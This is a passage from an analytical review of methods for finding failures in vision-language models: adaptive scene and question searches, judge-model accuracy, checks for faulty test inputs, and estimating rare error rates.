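| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 12.0 | 33.5 | 42.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 80.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 42.5 |

The driving results held up well on new scenes. When a model fails all 20 new scenes, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate starts at 83%. After three failures out of five, it would start at 15%, even before correcting for selection. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of interval for scene types specified in advance, and found that Qwen-VL gave wrong and unsafe answers at least 90% of the time on right turns in the rain.

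Indoors, most of the averages fell below the 60% threshold, partly because some searches had found fewer than ten failure modes. Their "top ten" therefore included sets that had never reached 60%. The Gaussian-process run for GLM had found only two failure modes, so its 42.5% average looks fairly good. The random column has the same problem in both domains. For Gemini on driving, at least seven of the ten random sets had not met the threshold.

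Claude Sonnet's indoor beam search had found at least ten failure modes, so all the retested sets had originally failed at least three scenes out of five. On new scenes, they failed 2.2% of the time. A set with that true failure rate would fail three or more of five scenes about once in 10,000 tries, so chance can't explain ten such sets. Something else must have differed between the search and the retest. For example, the five original pictures of a kitchen may have shared a fault, or the program may have used a different question, since several safety rules can match the same scene. Chaudhary and colleagues don't explain the drop.

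The retests also reverse the paper's conclusion that beam search is the more effective method indoors, which was based on beam search usually finding more failure modes. On new scenes, the Gaussian process's top sets failed more often than beam search's in seven of the eight indoor comparisons (five models, with Gemini tested at four thinking levels).

Wan and Wang reran their archived failures with the same pictures and questions, and about 90% recurred. This rules out random variation between runs as the main cause, but a retest also needs new scenes to show whether similar pictures would fail.

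### How conditions combine

Some combinations are easier than their parts. For Gemini on driving, sets with a near container failed 27.0% of the time and sets with a traffic cone 17.3%, but sets with both failed only 5.7%. In the other direction, sets with a far barrier and cloudy weather failed 65% of the time. Chaudhary and colleagues compare such figures with the rate they would expect if the two conditions caused failures independently:

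$$F(A) + F(B) - F(A)\,F(B)$$

$F(A)$ is the average failure rate of all tested sets that contain condition $A$. This gives 39.7% for the container and cone, and 49.4% for the barrier and clouds.

The formula predicts too many failures, because $F(A)$ also includes failures that $A$ did not cause. If a model fails 20% of scenes whatever the conditions, the formula predicts 36% for any pair, so every pair seems to make the task easier. The evidence for the container and cone is stronger, since their 5.7% failure rate is below the rate for either condition. But that figure comes from seven sets, or about two wrong answers in 35, and the barrier and clouds appeared together in only four sets. Chaudhary and colleagues treat these numbers as rough indications.

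An added condition can also change the expected answer. Sets with a red light in Town02 never failed, though the formula predicts a 36.6% failure rate. A red light may make the right choice obvious without helping the model perceive anything else on the road.

To find out whether models overlook the hazards, Chaudhary and colleagues added statements to the prompt for the model to judge true or false, such as "A cyclist is directly ahead of ego" ("ego" is the car). Gemini judged the statements about a nearby container correctly 97.6% of the time, but those about approaching an intersection only 20.9% of the time. They conclude that Gemini sees the container and then reasons badly. That conclusion is too strong, because a statement that mentions a container prompts the model to look for one. Without that hint, Gemini might have missed the container.

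### Failures that transfer

The sets that defeated Gemini also defeated other models. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemini's top ten driving sets from the Gaussian-process run on four other models, which failed 76% to 88% of the scenes. Their failure rates on random sets were 17% to 45%. Indoors, Gemini's sets raised Claude Sonnet's failure rate from 0.7% to 30.5%, but GLM's only from 4.1% to 8.5%. (The same comparison gives 7.8% for Gemini itself indoors, which is its average over the whole search. The retests gave 75.0%.)

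Shared failures could mean that the models have the same weakness, or that the expected answer is wrong for all of them, since a search for wrong answers also finds mistakes in the answer key. The second explanation is a serious possibility for indoor scenes. Two of the researchers checked 200 indoor images, on which the model had given 21 wrong answers. They traced four to faulty images and called the expected answer debatable in seven, all showing a covered electrical outlet near a toddler. Under the rules, a covered outlet poses no shock risk, but the cover was often hard to see. All five beam search failure modes listed for Gemini at its highest thinking level include this same combination, some with other objects added.

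### Simulated roads and generated kitchens

Revelio can find only failures that involve the conditions on its list. For example, it can't discover that a model misreads roadworks signs, because no condition mentions them. The tester can add conditions, and writing dozens of them is still much less work than labelling thousands of photographs.

The rules also count very different mistakes equally. In one published example, Claude Sonnet made an emergency stop for a barrier far ahead in fog when the expected answer was to slow down, and this counts as much as driving into a container. One of Haiku's main failure modes on driving involved a bus stop, which the program places in the lane by default. Haiku said it was at the side of the road, where a real bus stop would be.

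Sorokin and Friedl tested how well simulated scenes stand in for real ones. They rebuilt 53 of their computer-generated car interiors in a real vehicle, using a doll for the baby, and gave both versions to a BMW prototype. For 89% of the features, such as whether the driver wore a seat belt, the prototype was right on both versions or wrong on both. With 12 features per scene, that leaves an average of more than one disagreement per scene. Their test counts a scene as a failure if even one feature is wrong, so many failures might not recur in the real car.

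Sorokin and Friedl also tried to make their pictures more realistic with image generators, including Google's Nano Banana, from the same family as the generator Revelio uses for its kitchens. The generators sometimes moved the driver's arms or changed the camera angle, which can make the expected answer wrong.

In Revelio's driving test, the model makes one decision about one picture. A real car gets a new view of the road a moment later and can correct a mistake or make it worse. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, test robot-control models on whole tasks instead. Their search varies 25 numbers that set features of the scene, such as the positions of objects, the camera and the light, and runs the robot four times in each scene. It looks for scenes that often cause failure and that also produce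 different internal states in the model.

Zhao and colleagues estimate the failure rate from four runs, which is even coarser than Revelio's five. They also set the rate to zero when all four runs fail, because they want successful runs to train on. A scene in which the robot fails 90% of the time has a 66% chance of four straight failures, so their search would usually give it the same score as a scene in which the robot never fails.

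## How can a real failure be told from a faulty test?

Suppose a target model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and a judge model marks the answers. The judge correctly marks all 100 mistakes as wrong, but it also marks 5% of the 900 right answers as wrong, which adds 45 false failures. The judge is right 95.5% of the time, yet 31% of the failures it reports are false, and a search for failures would collect these along with the real ones. The share of false failures grows as the target model improves. If the target model made only 20 mistakes, the same judge would report 69 failures, and 71% of them would be false.

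Altering an input can also produce a false failure. A paraphrase, a generated picture or a left-right flip can change the right answer, and if the answer key still has the old one, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Retesting on new scenes rules out chance failures but not these false ones, because a wrong answer key produces the same false failure every time.

Training a question generator to cause wrong answers can also make it produce more invalid questions. Before training, 83.7% of the questions from Jain and colleagues' generator were valid. After training, the share was 83.4% when the reward penalised invalid questions, and 75.8% when invalid questions simply received no reward.

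### Edits that should keep the answer

*VLTest*, a tool that Duan, Lin and Yang published in October 2026, checks the expected answer before it reports a failure. It covers three tasks: deciding whether a caption matches a photograph, deciding whether a statement about two photographs is true, and answering short questions about a photograph. The main experiment uses six fine-tuned models, two per task. Each model has 100 seeds, all of which it answers correctly.

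VLTest edits a picture with a network called VQGAN, which converts the picture into a 32-by-32 grid of codes and can turn a grid back into a picture. There are 8,192 possible codes, each standing for a kind of visual detail. VLTest replaces each of the 15 most common codes in the grid, wherever it occurs, with another code. A close replacement might change the shade of a tennis court slightly, while a distant one might make the court look like a different surface.

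A paraphrasing model writes five versions of the text, and a language model swaps up to five words in each, leaving names and numbers unchanged. VLTest keeps the results closest in meaning to the original.

Filters then discard edits that probably changed the answer. A rewording passes only if a language model finds that it and the original imply each other. An edited picture must stay similar to the original, and for some tasks the picture and text must also still fit together. According to the judge, 86.5% of picture edits and 78.8% of rewordings kept the expected answer before filtering. Filtering raised these shares to 95.4% and 93.1%, but it also discarded 9% of the good picture edits and 16% of the good rewordings.

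The judge, Llama-4-Maverick, receives the seed and its known answer. It first checks whether the altered input is valid and still has that answer, without access to the target model's output. In a separate call, it checks whether that output is wrong. This order prevents a plausible but wrong output from influencing the judge's assessment of the right answer. Having the seed's answer also makes the task easier than answering from scratch, though it may bias the judge toward finding that nothing has changed.

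### Four inputs for one failure

One VLTest example uses a photograph of brown donuts. The picture edit changes their shading, and the text edit rewords the question. The table shows the target model's answer to each combination of picture and question.

| | "What color are the donuts?" | "Which color do these donuts have?" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture before the edit | Brown (seed) | Brown (text-only) |
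| Picture after the edit | Brown (image-only) | Yellow (joint) |

VLTest compares the model's answers on the original input, a version with only the image changed, one with only the text changed, and one with both changed. It reports a joint failure only if the judge finds that all four have the same expected answer and the model gets only the last one wrong. Without the single-change versions, a tester couldn't tell whether one change alone would have caused the mistake. MoST's image-only, text-only and joint searches each produced their own inputs, so the results don't show whether a particular joint failure needed both changes.

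VLTest also passes the seed picture through VQGAN, because converting a picture into codes and back changes small details. This step alone changed the target model's answer for 4% to 9% of the seeds. If VLTest had compared edited pictures with the untouched photograph, it would have counted some of those changes as effects of the edits.

When a test edits both the picture and the text, the combined input needs its own check, even if each edit passes alone. Suppose one edit makes a red ball slightly orange and another changes "a red ball" to "a crimson ball". The caption may still be acceptable after either edit alone, but "crimson" is wrong for the orange ball. In 8.3% of the apparent joint failures, the two edits together changed the expected answer, although neither did alone.

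### How many apparent failures were real?

In the main experiment, VLTest flagged 148,314 altered inputs on which the target model's answer no longer matched the known answer. The judge confirmed 81.7% of them as failures. In another 14.8%, the expected answer had changed. In 2.1%, the input was invalid or the judge abstained, and in 1.4%, the model had given a correct answer in other words, such as a synonym. The judge confirmed 86% to 92% of the flagged failures from picture edits, depending on the model, and 77% to 87% of those from rewordings.

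Counting every changed answer as a failure can make an unfiltered test generator look better than a filtered one. On three of the models, the judge confirmed 81.6% of cases as real failures with the filters and 71.8% without them. At those rates, 100 changed answers from an unfiltered generator would include about 72 real failures, while 90 from a filtered one would include about 73.

Nine graduate students checked samples of the judge's decisions. They agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures that VLTest reported, depending on the task and the type of failure. Each figure comes from a small sample. For joint failures, the percentages imply that 105 of 114 were real, and the lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals for the three tasks are between 75% and 82%.

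The judge rejected 22.5% of the apparent joint failures. The students agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections they checked, so the judge had rejected some real failures. After correcting for wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, about 74% of the apparent joint failures were real, close to the 77.5% that the judge accepted.

Checking the joint input itself ruled out 19.7% of the apparent joint failures. Checking the image-only and text-only inputs ruled out only another 2.8%, partly because VLTest tried only combinations whose halves the model had already answered correctly. Much of that 2.8% may be noise, because in about as many cases the judge rated the old answer as still correct for one of the halves, then marked the model wrong for giving it.

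VLTest also misses some failures because it counts only changed answers. If an edit changes the right answer and the model repeats the old one, the model is wrong but VLTest doesn't count it. This may be common. For PaliGemma, one of the two question-answering models, about 88 of every 1,000 filtered picture edits produced an answer that didn't match, and the judge rejected about nine of those. In a separate sample from all three tasks, about 46 of every 1,000 filtered picture edits did not keep the expected answer. PaliGemma probably repeated the old answer for most such edits, although some of the pictures may have been too damaged to have a right answer.

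The main experiment found 85,390 joint failures from only 600 pairings of a seed with a model, or about 142 per pairing. Duan and colleagues note that these are failing inputs, not separate faults. In a sample of 180 joint failures, 52 involved matching attributes to the right objects and 46 involved spatial or other relations. Another 34 involved counts or words such as "all", mostly in the task with statements about two photographs.

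VLTest also found joint failures in 11% to 25% of the combinations it tried on newer, general-purpose models. On each task, Qwen3-VL-32B had 20% to 29% fewer joint failures than Qwen3-VL-8B. The commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer current, and VLTest had only 38 to 45 usable seeds per task for each.

### Do the two edits interact?

A joint failure may need both edits without any special interaction between image and text. Each edit might make the model a little less sure, and the two losses together might be enough to change the answer. VLTest separates these cases with a *margin*, $\eta$, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong answer the model gave to the joint input. If the two edits simply add up, the margin on the joint input should be

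$$\tilde{\eta}_{\text{joint}} = \eta_{\text{image}} + \eta_{\text{text}} - \eta_{\text{seed}}$$

Suppose the margin is 2.0 on the seed, 0.8 after the picture edit and 0.9 after the rewording. The edits lower the margin by 1.2 and 1.1, so adding their effects predicts a margin of −0.3 when both are applied, which is enough to explain the failure. If the margin after the rewording were 1.5 instead, the prediction would be +0.3 and the model should stay correct, so a failure would have to come from an interaction between the edits.

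By this test, only 16.5% of the 84,768 joint failures with usable scores were interactions, ranging from 13.8% to 22.6% across the six models. In most of the rest, the margin fell less with both edits than the sum of its drops with each edit alone, so their effects partly overlapped. The exact split depends on the scale used, since effects that add up in log-probabilities don't add up in probabilities.

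The additive failures are still real, and image-only and text-only tests would miss them. But a tester who can see the model's scores on those tests could predict many of the failures, then run the joint input to confirm them.

### A fixed list against two searches

Duan and colleagues compared their edits with two older methods that use the target model's scores to choose what to try next. SINVAD, which they adapted to VQGAN, is a genetic search over pictures. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to the model's answer and replaces them with synonyms. The researchers allowed each method 1,000 calls per seed and applied the same filters and judge to all.

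| | Confirmed failures per 1,000 calls | Seeds with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| VLTest, picture edits | 37–79 | 75.7% |
| SINVAD | 19–43 | 63.4% |
| VLTest, rewordings | 34–74 | 71.0% |
| TextFooler | 14–31 | 56.7% |

VLTest found 1.8 to 2.1 times as many failures as SINVAD and 2.3 to 2.5 times as many as TextFooler, even though it goes through its single edits in a fixed order and ignores the model's earlier answers. This shows that the choice of edits can matter more than an adaptive search. It doesn't show that feedback is useless, because the methods also make different kinds of edits.

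VLTest does use feedback when it combines edits. It first tries pairs in which the model answered both halves correctly, because only those can count as joint failures. This ordering raised the yield by 16% to 17% on average. Before the change, 14.8% of the calls had gone to pairs that could almost never count, and skipping them should by itself raise the yield by about 17%. The feedback therefore saved calls but did not help VLTest find weaker spots in the model. When Duan and colleagues applied the same ordering to edits from SINVAD and TextFooler, VLTest's own edits still produced about 1.3 times as many joint failures.

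### How often do judges agree with people?

Other studies also compared their judges or altered inputs with human opinion, but they measured different things.

| Study | What decides whether the model failed | Result of the human check |
|---|---|---|
| *VLTest* | Llama-4-Maverick, given the seed's answer | People confirmed 88.8–94.6% of reported failures |
| Jain and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 80% agreement on whether questions were valid, 75% on whether answers had failed |
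| Xu and colleagues (training) | GPT-4o if confident, otherwise a person | 88.12% agreement when GPT-4o was confident, 61.14% when it was not |
| Weissl and colleagues (MoST) | Overlap between predicted and correct boxes | 60–76% of assessments found the altered input usable |

VLTest's figure is the share of reported failures that were real. Agreement also counts answers that the judge and people both marked correct, so a judge can agree with people most of the time and still report many false failures, as in the example with 1,000 questions.

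Jain and colleagues collected five human opinions on each of 2,000 questions and 1,200 answers. Gemini's 80% agreement with people on whether questions were valid is weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems. Gemini called about 83% of the trained questioner's questions valid. If people accepted a similar share, a judge that called every question valid would agree with them about 83% of the time.

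The 75% agreement on failures leaves even more uncertainty about the reported failure rate. Let $g$ be the reported rate, $u$ the share of answers that are right but that the judge marks wrong, and $m$ the share that are wrong but that the judge marks right. The true rate is

$$f = g - u + m$$

The reported rate for the questioner trained with reinforcement learning was 47.6%, and $u + m$ was 25%. The true rate would be 22.6% if all the judge's errors were false alarms, 72.6% if they were all missed mistakes, and 47.6% if the two kinds were equally common. These figures assume that the human checkers were right and that the checked sample was typical. Publishing $u$ and $m$ separately would let readers calculate the true rate under the same assumptions.

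Comparisons between question generators are more reliable if the judge makes the same errors on every generator's questions. But training rewards questions that lead to a "wrong" verdict, so it may favour questions that confuse the judge. Jain and colleagues reduced this risk by using a different judge in training. They also report that their human study confirmed the gains were real. Two judges can still share a weakness, such as miscounting the same crowd.

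Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a verdict on each case five times. They accepted the majority verdict only if at least four runs agreed and each of those runs reported a confidence of at least 0.90. People judged the other cases, which was a good use of their time because GPT-4o's verdicts matched human ones far less often there. About 12% of the accepted verdicts still differed from human ones. These errors could affect training but not the final results, which were based on human marking.

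Xu and colleagues describe the generator's training inconsistently. They gave unanswerable questions the lowest score, −1, but one sentence includes them among the questions the generator should prefer. The results suggest that this sentence is a mistake, since only 7.75% of the trained generator's questions were unanswerable.

### When people disagree about the test

MoST doesn't need a judge model, because the correct box around an object stays in the same place when the prompt changes. Weissl and colleagues also ignored the names the target model gave to the objects, since "pachyderm" is a reasonable label for an elephant when the prompt uses that word. These choices don't establish whether a person could still do the task from the altered picture and prompt.

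Online workers gave 2,976 assessments of 144 altered inputs. They could draw boxes or reject an input as unclear. For the inputs that Qwen3-VL had failed on, they rejected 21.6% because of the prompt and 11.5% because of the picture, so some of the model's apparent weakness to altered text may come from prompts that people also found unclear.

The workers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement score, Randolph's kappa, was 0.2. With two possible verdicts, this means that a pair of workers agreed about 60% of the time. If every worker had accepted two thirds of the inputs at random, pairs would have agreed about 56% of the time. The rejections are therefore weak evidence of which inputs were faulty.

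Workers who accepted an input drew fairly accurate boxes, with an average overlap (IoU) of 0.47 to 0.54, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the models. The comparison favours people because the search chose inputs on which the models did badly. Without a human score on the unaltered pictures, it's also unclear how much the alterations hurt human performance.

### What judges overlook

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B as judges. Its benchmark, FOCUS, contains more than 4,000 altered answers and generated pictures. Most have a deliberate error, such as "labrador" instead of "dalmatian" in the description of a photograph. The rest have changes that human reviewers considered harmless, such as paraphrases.

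The table shows the percentage of alterations to a written answer that did not affect the verdict. The ranges cover the four judges and, in the first two rows, four styles of prompt. A good judge would have low numbers in the first column and high numbers in the second.

| What the judge sees | Real errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 24.6–47.6 | 25.8–50.0 |
| Original and altered answers side by side | 11.6–22.8 | 12.0–22.5 |
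| One answer plus a correct reference | 15.1–21.8 | 17.3–26.1 |

Judges that compared answers side by side reacted to harmless changes about as often as to real errors, so their verdicts were little help in telling the two apart. Some of the harmless changes may have been borderline, since they include attempted errors that reviewers decided did not deserve a lower score. Khan and colleagues still conclude that side-by-side comparison is the most reliable method, because judges miss the fewest errors that way.

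More reasoning helped when judges scored written answers one at a time, but it generally made side-by-side comparisons worse. Judges also sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score, though counting those mentions as detections improved the results only slightly.

FOCUS uses open-ended answers, many of them good except for one subtle error. These rates are therefore more relevant to tests in which the target model describes a scene in full sentences, and don't apply directly to a judge that only has to tell "brown" from "yellow".

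FOCUS also matters for tests that use generated pictures, because someone has to check that each picture shows what it should. VLM judges that scored one picture at a time missed 32% to 56% of the errors, and violations of physics or common sense were the hardest to notice. So a VLM would be a poor replacement for the two researchers who checked Revelio's generated kitchens by hand.

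## How strong is the evidence that perturbation tests miss failures?

Papers on adaptive search usually begin with a complaint about fixed tests. Xu and colleagues object that tests built on flips, crops, noise and paraphrases make little use of observed failures when it comes to writing new questions. Jain and colleagues add that existing benchmarks leave entire categories of failure untested. These complaints combine three separate claims:

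- Robustness scores leave out mistakes that the model already makes on the seed.
- A perturbation suite never asks about abilities that its seed questions don't require.
- A fixed list contains too few settings, so it misses failures that other strengths or combinations would cause.

The claim about seed mistakes and most of the claim about abilities follow from how the scores work, but the claim about settings has to be tested by experiment.

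### What follows from the design

Consistent errors cancel out of the robustness drop and don't lower stability scores, but clean accuracy, which most suites also report, does count them.

Some adaptive searches discard seeds that the model gets wrong, so their results leave out errors on unaltered inputs. *VLTest* kept 61% to 84% of the seeds it sampled, depending on the model, and the model had answered most of the rest wrongly. Weissl and colleagues left Gemma-3-4B and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, the weakest models they tried, out of parts of their analysis because both failed on at least 95% of the unaltered pictures. A search that needs a correct starting answer could reveal almost nothing about these two models.

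The claim about abilities is also true for any given seed question, since blurring the image does not turn "What colour is the bus?" into a counting question. But testers can cover more abilities by choosing other seeds. Saxena and colleagues ran their corruptions on MMBench, which covers 20 abilities. Some of these, such as object position and reading text, are also on the list that Xu and colleagues gave their question generator.

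To show that a trained generator finds weaknesses that a broad benchmark misses, someone would have to sort the benchmark's questions by skill and test the same model on them. Jain and colleagues came fairly close by training one of their comparison questioners on questions from seven existing benchmarks, but their comparison used the questions it wrote, not the benchmark questions.

Whether a perturbation test includes enough settings depends on how the model behaves between them. Three severities of blur may be enough if accuracy falls smoothly as blur increases. But a test that applies only one alteration at a time will miss a failure that occurs only when fog and a misspelt word appear together, however many severities it includes.

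Wan and Wang's full grid is the most direct evidence that short lists miss failures. A list of single alterations would by definition have caught none of the failures they studied, and their covering array caught only a little over half. But they also fixed their most successful list before testing the target, so the result supports using better lists and doesn't show that a search has to adapt.

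### Baselines in seven studies

| Study | Compared with | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Weissl and colleagues (MoST) | Its own image-only, text-only and joint searches | Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B, Kimi-VL, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
| *VLTest* | Two searches guided by the model's scores, random pairing, a predefined list of transformations | Qwen3-VL-32B, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Xu and colleagues (FuzzingRL) | Untrained question generators, with and without role prompts | Qwen3-VL-32B, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
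| Jain and colleagues | Untrained and fine-tuned questioners, ConMe's prompts, expert iteration | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Liu and colleagues (AuditDM) | The same auditor without training | PaliGemma2, Gemma3 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues (Revelio) | Random sets of conditions | Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-VL-235B, GLM-4.6V-Flash |
| Sorokin and Friedl | Randomly generated car interiors | GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, MoonDream2 |

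None of the seven studies compared its search with a standard perturbation suite, such as the 133 settings of VLM-RobustBench, on the same model with the same number of calls and the same oracle. Adaptive search plausibly finds failures that such suites miss, but this has not been tested.

Two of the studies could have come much closer to showing whether perturbation tests miss failures, with little extra work. MoST's image corruptions vary continuously between severity levels that earlier researchers had defined, so Weissl and colleagues could have run those levels as a fixed list. Two of FuzzingRL's eight roles are ordinary perturbations. Xu and colleagues could therefore have compared perturbations with new kinds of question on the same photographs by reporting a failure rate for each role, but they report only the rate over all roles.

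*VLTest* comes closest to the missing comparison. One of its baselines comes from MetaRA, an earlier tool that changes pictures and questions in predefined ways. The study ran the applicable MetaRA changes on two question-answering models, PaliGemma and BEiT-3, with the same call budget and judge as its own method. The table gives the average number of joint failures for the two models.

| Method | Per 1,000 calls in the budget | Per 1,000 calls actually made |
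|---|---|---|
| MetaRA's predefined changes | 66 | 128 |
| VLTest in a fixed order | 162 | 162 |
| VLTest using earlier answers to order its tests | 185 | 185 |

MetaRA's list ran out of combinations after about half the budget, which explains much of the gap in the first column and supports the claim that a short list misses failures. VLTest keeps most of its lead even without using the model's earlier answers, which add only about 14%, so its main advantage was having more useful edits to try.

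MetaRA's list also found at least one joint failure on 90.5% of the seeds, so the longer search mostly added more failing versions of pictures the short list had already flagged. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because VLTest filters out edits that probably change the right answer before testing them, and MetaRA's list had no such filter. MetaRA's changes also aren't a graded corruption suite like VLM-RobustBench.

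### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use several methods to test the same current model on the same random sample of photographs, including those whose seed question the model gets wrong. One method would be the 133-setting suite. Another would apply the same alterations at random strengths and in random combinations, and a third would search those strengths and combinations adaptively. A trained and an untrained question generator would each write new questions about the photographs, to separate the benefit of training from the benefit of asking something new. One judge would mark all the results without knowing which method had produced them, and people would check a sample of the marks.

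Every method would get the same number of calls to the target model. This matters because MoST can use 5,050 calls on a single picture, enough to run all 133 settings on 37 pictures.

Training calls should count too. Liu and colleagues trained their auditor for 1,000 steps with 256 examples per step, or about 256,000 examples. They then gave the trained and untrained auditors 20,000 attempts each, of which 91.1% and 21.4% succeeded. Suppose each training example took one call to the target, and the untrained auditor could spend those calls on extra attempts. The trained auditor would catch up after $n$ attempts, where

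$$0.911\,n = 0.214\,(n + 256{,}000), \qquad n \approx 79{,}000$$

The true figure is lower, because the trained auditor also finds failures during training. Still, training the auditor is worthwhile only if the tester plans to use it a lot.

The experiment should retest each failure mode on new pictures and count failure modes rather than failing inputs. Otherwise, a method could win by finding a hundred versions of one mistake. If random combinations revealed as many failure modes as the adaptive search, fixed suites would need more settings but no feedback. If the untrained generator did as well as the trained one, broader question sets would be enough.

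### Existence is not frequency

Even if adaptive search clearly won the comparison, the main objection to it would remain. Every imperfect model fails somewhere, so a long enough search will find a failure. If each altered version of a picture had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a mistake, 5,050 tries would have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. It also warns that results may not transfer between search methods, so a model that passes one search could still fail another.

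In Revelio's driving test, Gemini 3 Flash's error rate depended heavily on how the search chose the scenes. At medium thinking, the model answered 9.5% of scenes wrongly under random conditions, 22.8% over the whole Gaussian-process search, and 96.0% on new scenes generated from the ten worst sets of conditions. The model, simulator and marking rules were the same throughout. Even the 9.5% doesn't estimate the error rate on real roads, because the random conditions put debris or a container in front of the car far more often than drivers meet them.

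Failure rates for a single skill have the same problem. When Jain and colleagues replaced their 3-billion-parameter questioner with a 7-billion-parameter one, which generated harder questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's failure rate on recognising user interfaces rose from 23.5% to 50.0%.

One reply is that developers have good reason to fix a repeatable failure even if nobody knows how common it is. Chaudhary and colleagues retested the Gaussian process's ten worst driving sets for each of five models, and all 50 sets failed on at least 80% of new scenes. Indoors, only 23 of 50 sets reached that threshold. For driving, 17 of random sampling's top 50 sets also reached it, so finding repeatable failures doesn't require an adaptive search, although the adaptive search found many more.

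A failure shared by several models also deserves to be taken seriously, because it is less likely to be a quirk of one model. All five models failed at least half the time with a distant traffic cone on a wet road, and with distant debris and a nearby container under cloud. Indoors, every model failed at least 65% of the time with the combination of an upright glass, a standing toddler and a closed cabinet, which the researchers attributed to excessive caution. But GLM-4.6V-Flash failed only 8.5% of the time on Gemini's ten worst indoor combinations. If this combination was one of the ten, it accounts for at least three quarters of GLM's failures on them. Models can also share a "failure" because the marking rule is debatable.

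Neither reply turns a search result into an error rate. For that, the tester has to weight each condition by how often it occurs:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{C} P(C)\, f(C)$$

$P(C)$ is the share of real inputs with condition $C$, and $f(C)$ is the failure rate under that condition. The conditions must cover all inputs without overlapping. Revelio's sets overlap, since a scene with debris in fog belongs to the sets for debris, for fog, and for both, so a developer would first have to divide them into separate cases. The developer would also need $P(C)$ from real use, since a simulator can't supply it.

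### Estimating rare failures

Random testing estimates frequency directly, but it works badly for rare failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a behaviour's probability is well below $1/n$, $n$ random tests will almost always find no cases, so the tests can't show whether the probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

Suppose distant debris in rain appears in one of every 2,000 pictures from a car's camera, and the model gets 96% of those pictures wrong. This condition alone adds $0.96/2{,}000 = 0.048\%$ to the error rate. If the model makes no other mistakes, a tester who marks its answers on 1,000 random pictures will probably see no failure at all:

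$$(1 - 0.00048)^{1000} \approx 0.62$$

If a model has no failures in 1,000 tests, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 0.3%, or six times the true rate. For a model that processes a million pictures a day, that result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 3,000 mistakes a day.

A search could do better here by identifying the condition. The tester would then measure the failure rate on a few dozen new pictures of debris in rain and count how often the condition occurs in a large archive. An archive of 100,000 pictures would contain about 50 examples, enough to estimate the share with a relative standard error of about 14%. The tester would not have to mark the model's answers on the other 99,950. The result is only a lower limit on the total error rate, because the search may have missed other conditions.

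Researchers have developed more general methods for text-only language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces a bad behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so the method can forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. The test queries need to resemble those in real use, so questions selected by a search would bias the forecast.

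Importance sampling draws more of the inputs likely to cause failures, then gives them less weight to correct for this. In principle, it could estimate an error rate from questions found by searching for failures. But the correction requires the probability that a real user would ask each question, and none of the question-generator studies estimates that.

### Which models the evidence covers

None of the seven studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, the current generations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Revelio tested the newest commercial models, which are from spring 2026, and most of the other targets are open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. It is therefore unknown how many failures adaptive search would find in today's leading models that a fixed suite would miss.

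The older results are weak evidence, because stronger models often failed less. When Sorokin and Friedl marked answers more leniently, they found failures only in the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and MoonDream2, and none in GPT-5-Chat. But among the small models that Jain and colleagues tested, the larger ones barely improved on some weaknesses. With the larger questioner, targets with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters failed at recognising logos 59.0%, 59.5% and 55.1% of the time. That range of sizes is too narrow to predict how a frontier model would perform.

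### Does training on the failures help?

Liu and colleagues trained their target models on examples from AuditDM and improved the models' scores on 16 standard benchmarks, not only on MMBench. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues retrained their targets.

For PaliGemma2-3B, the researchers added one generated example for each original training example in eight tasks, then removed the poor ones. Accuracy on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, rose from 76.0% to 85.3%, slightly above the 28-billion-parameter version. On ChartQA, which tests chart reading, it rose from 54.0% to 63.8%. The gain was only 1.5 points on RefCOCO, which tests locating objects, partly because editing a picture can move an object away from its marked position.

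The comparison model trained only on the original examples, so it saw about half as much data. A fairer comparison would also train it on the same number of additional examples from an untrained auditor. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from targeting weaknesses rather than from having more data.

Gemma3-4B improved on all eight of its general benchmarks, by 5.6 points on the exam questions of MMMU and 6.9 on RealWorldQA, but by only 0.4 on the hallucination test POPE. In a partial control on MMBench, training on questions Gemma had written itself raised its score by only 2.0 points, compared with 7.4 for training on the auditor's examples. This suggests that the auditor's examples were more useful than ordinary extra questions. But they included some that the auditor had produced before its own training and at several stages during it, so not all of them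 targeted known weaknesses.

These results show that the whole procedure can improve a model on tests outside the search, but not whether the original weaknesses are gone. To find out, the researchers could train a new auditor against the repaired model and see whether it succeeds less often than the first. They would also need to test the ability itself, because a model can learn to resist a search by discarding information it needs, as the robot models of Watanabe and colleagues did with colour.
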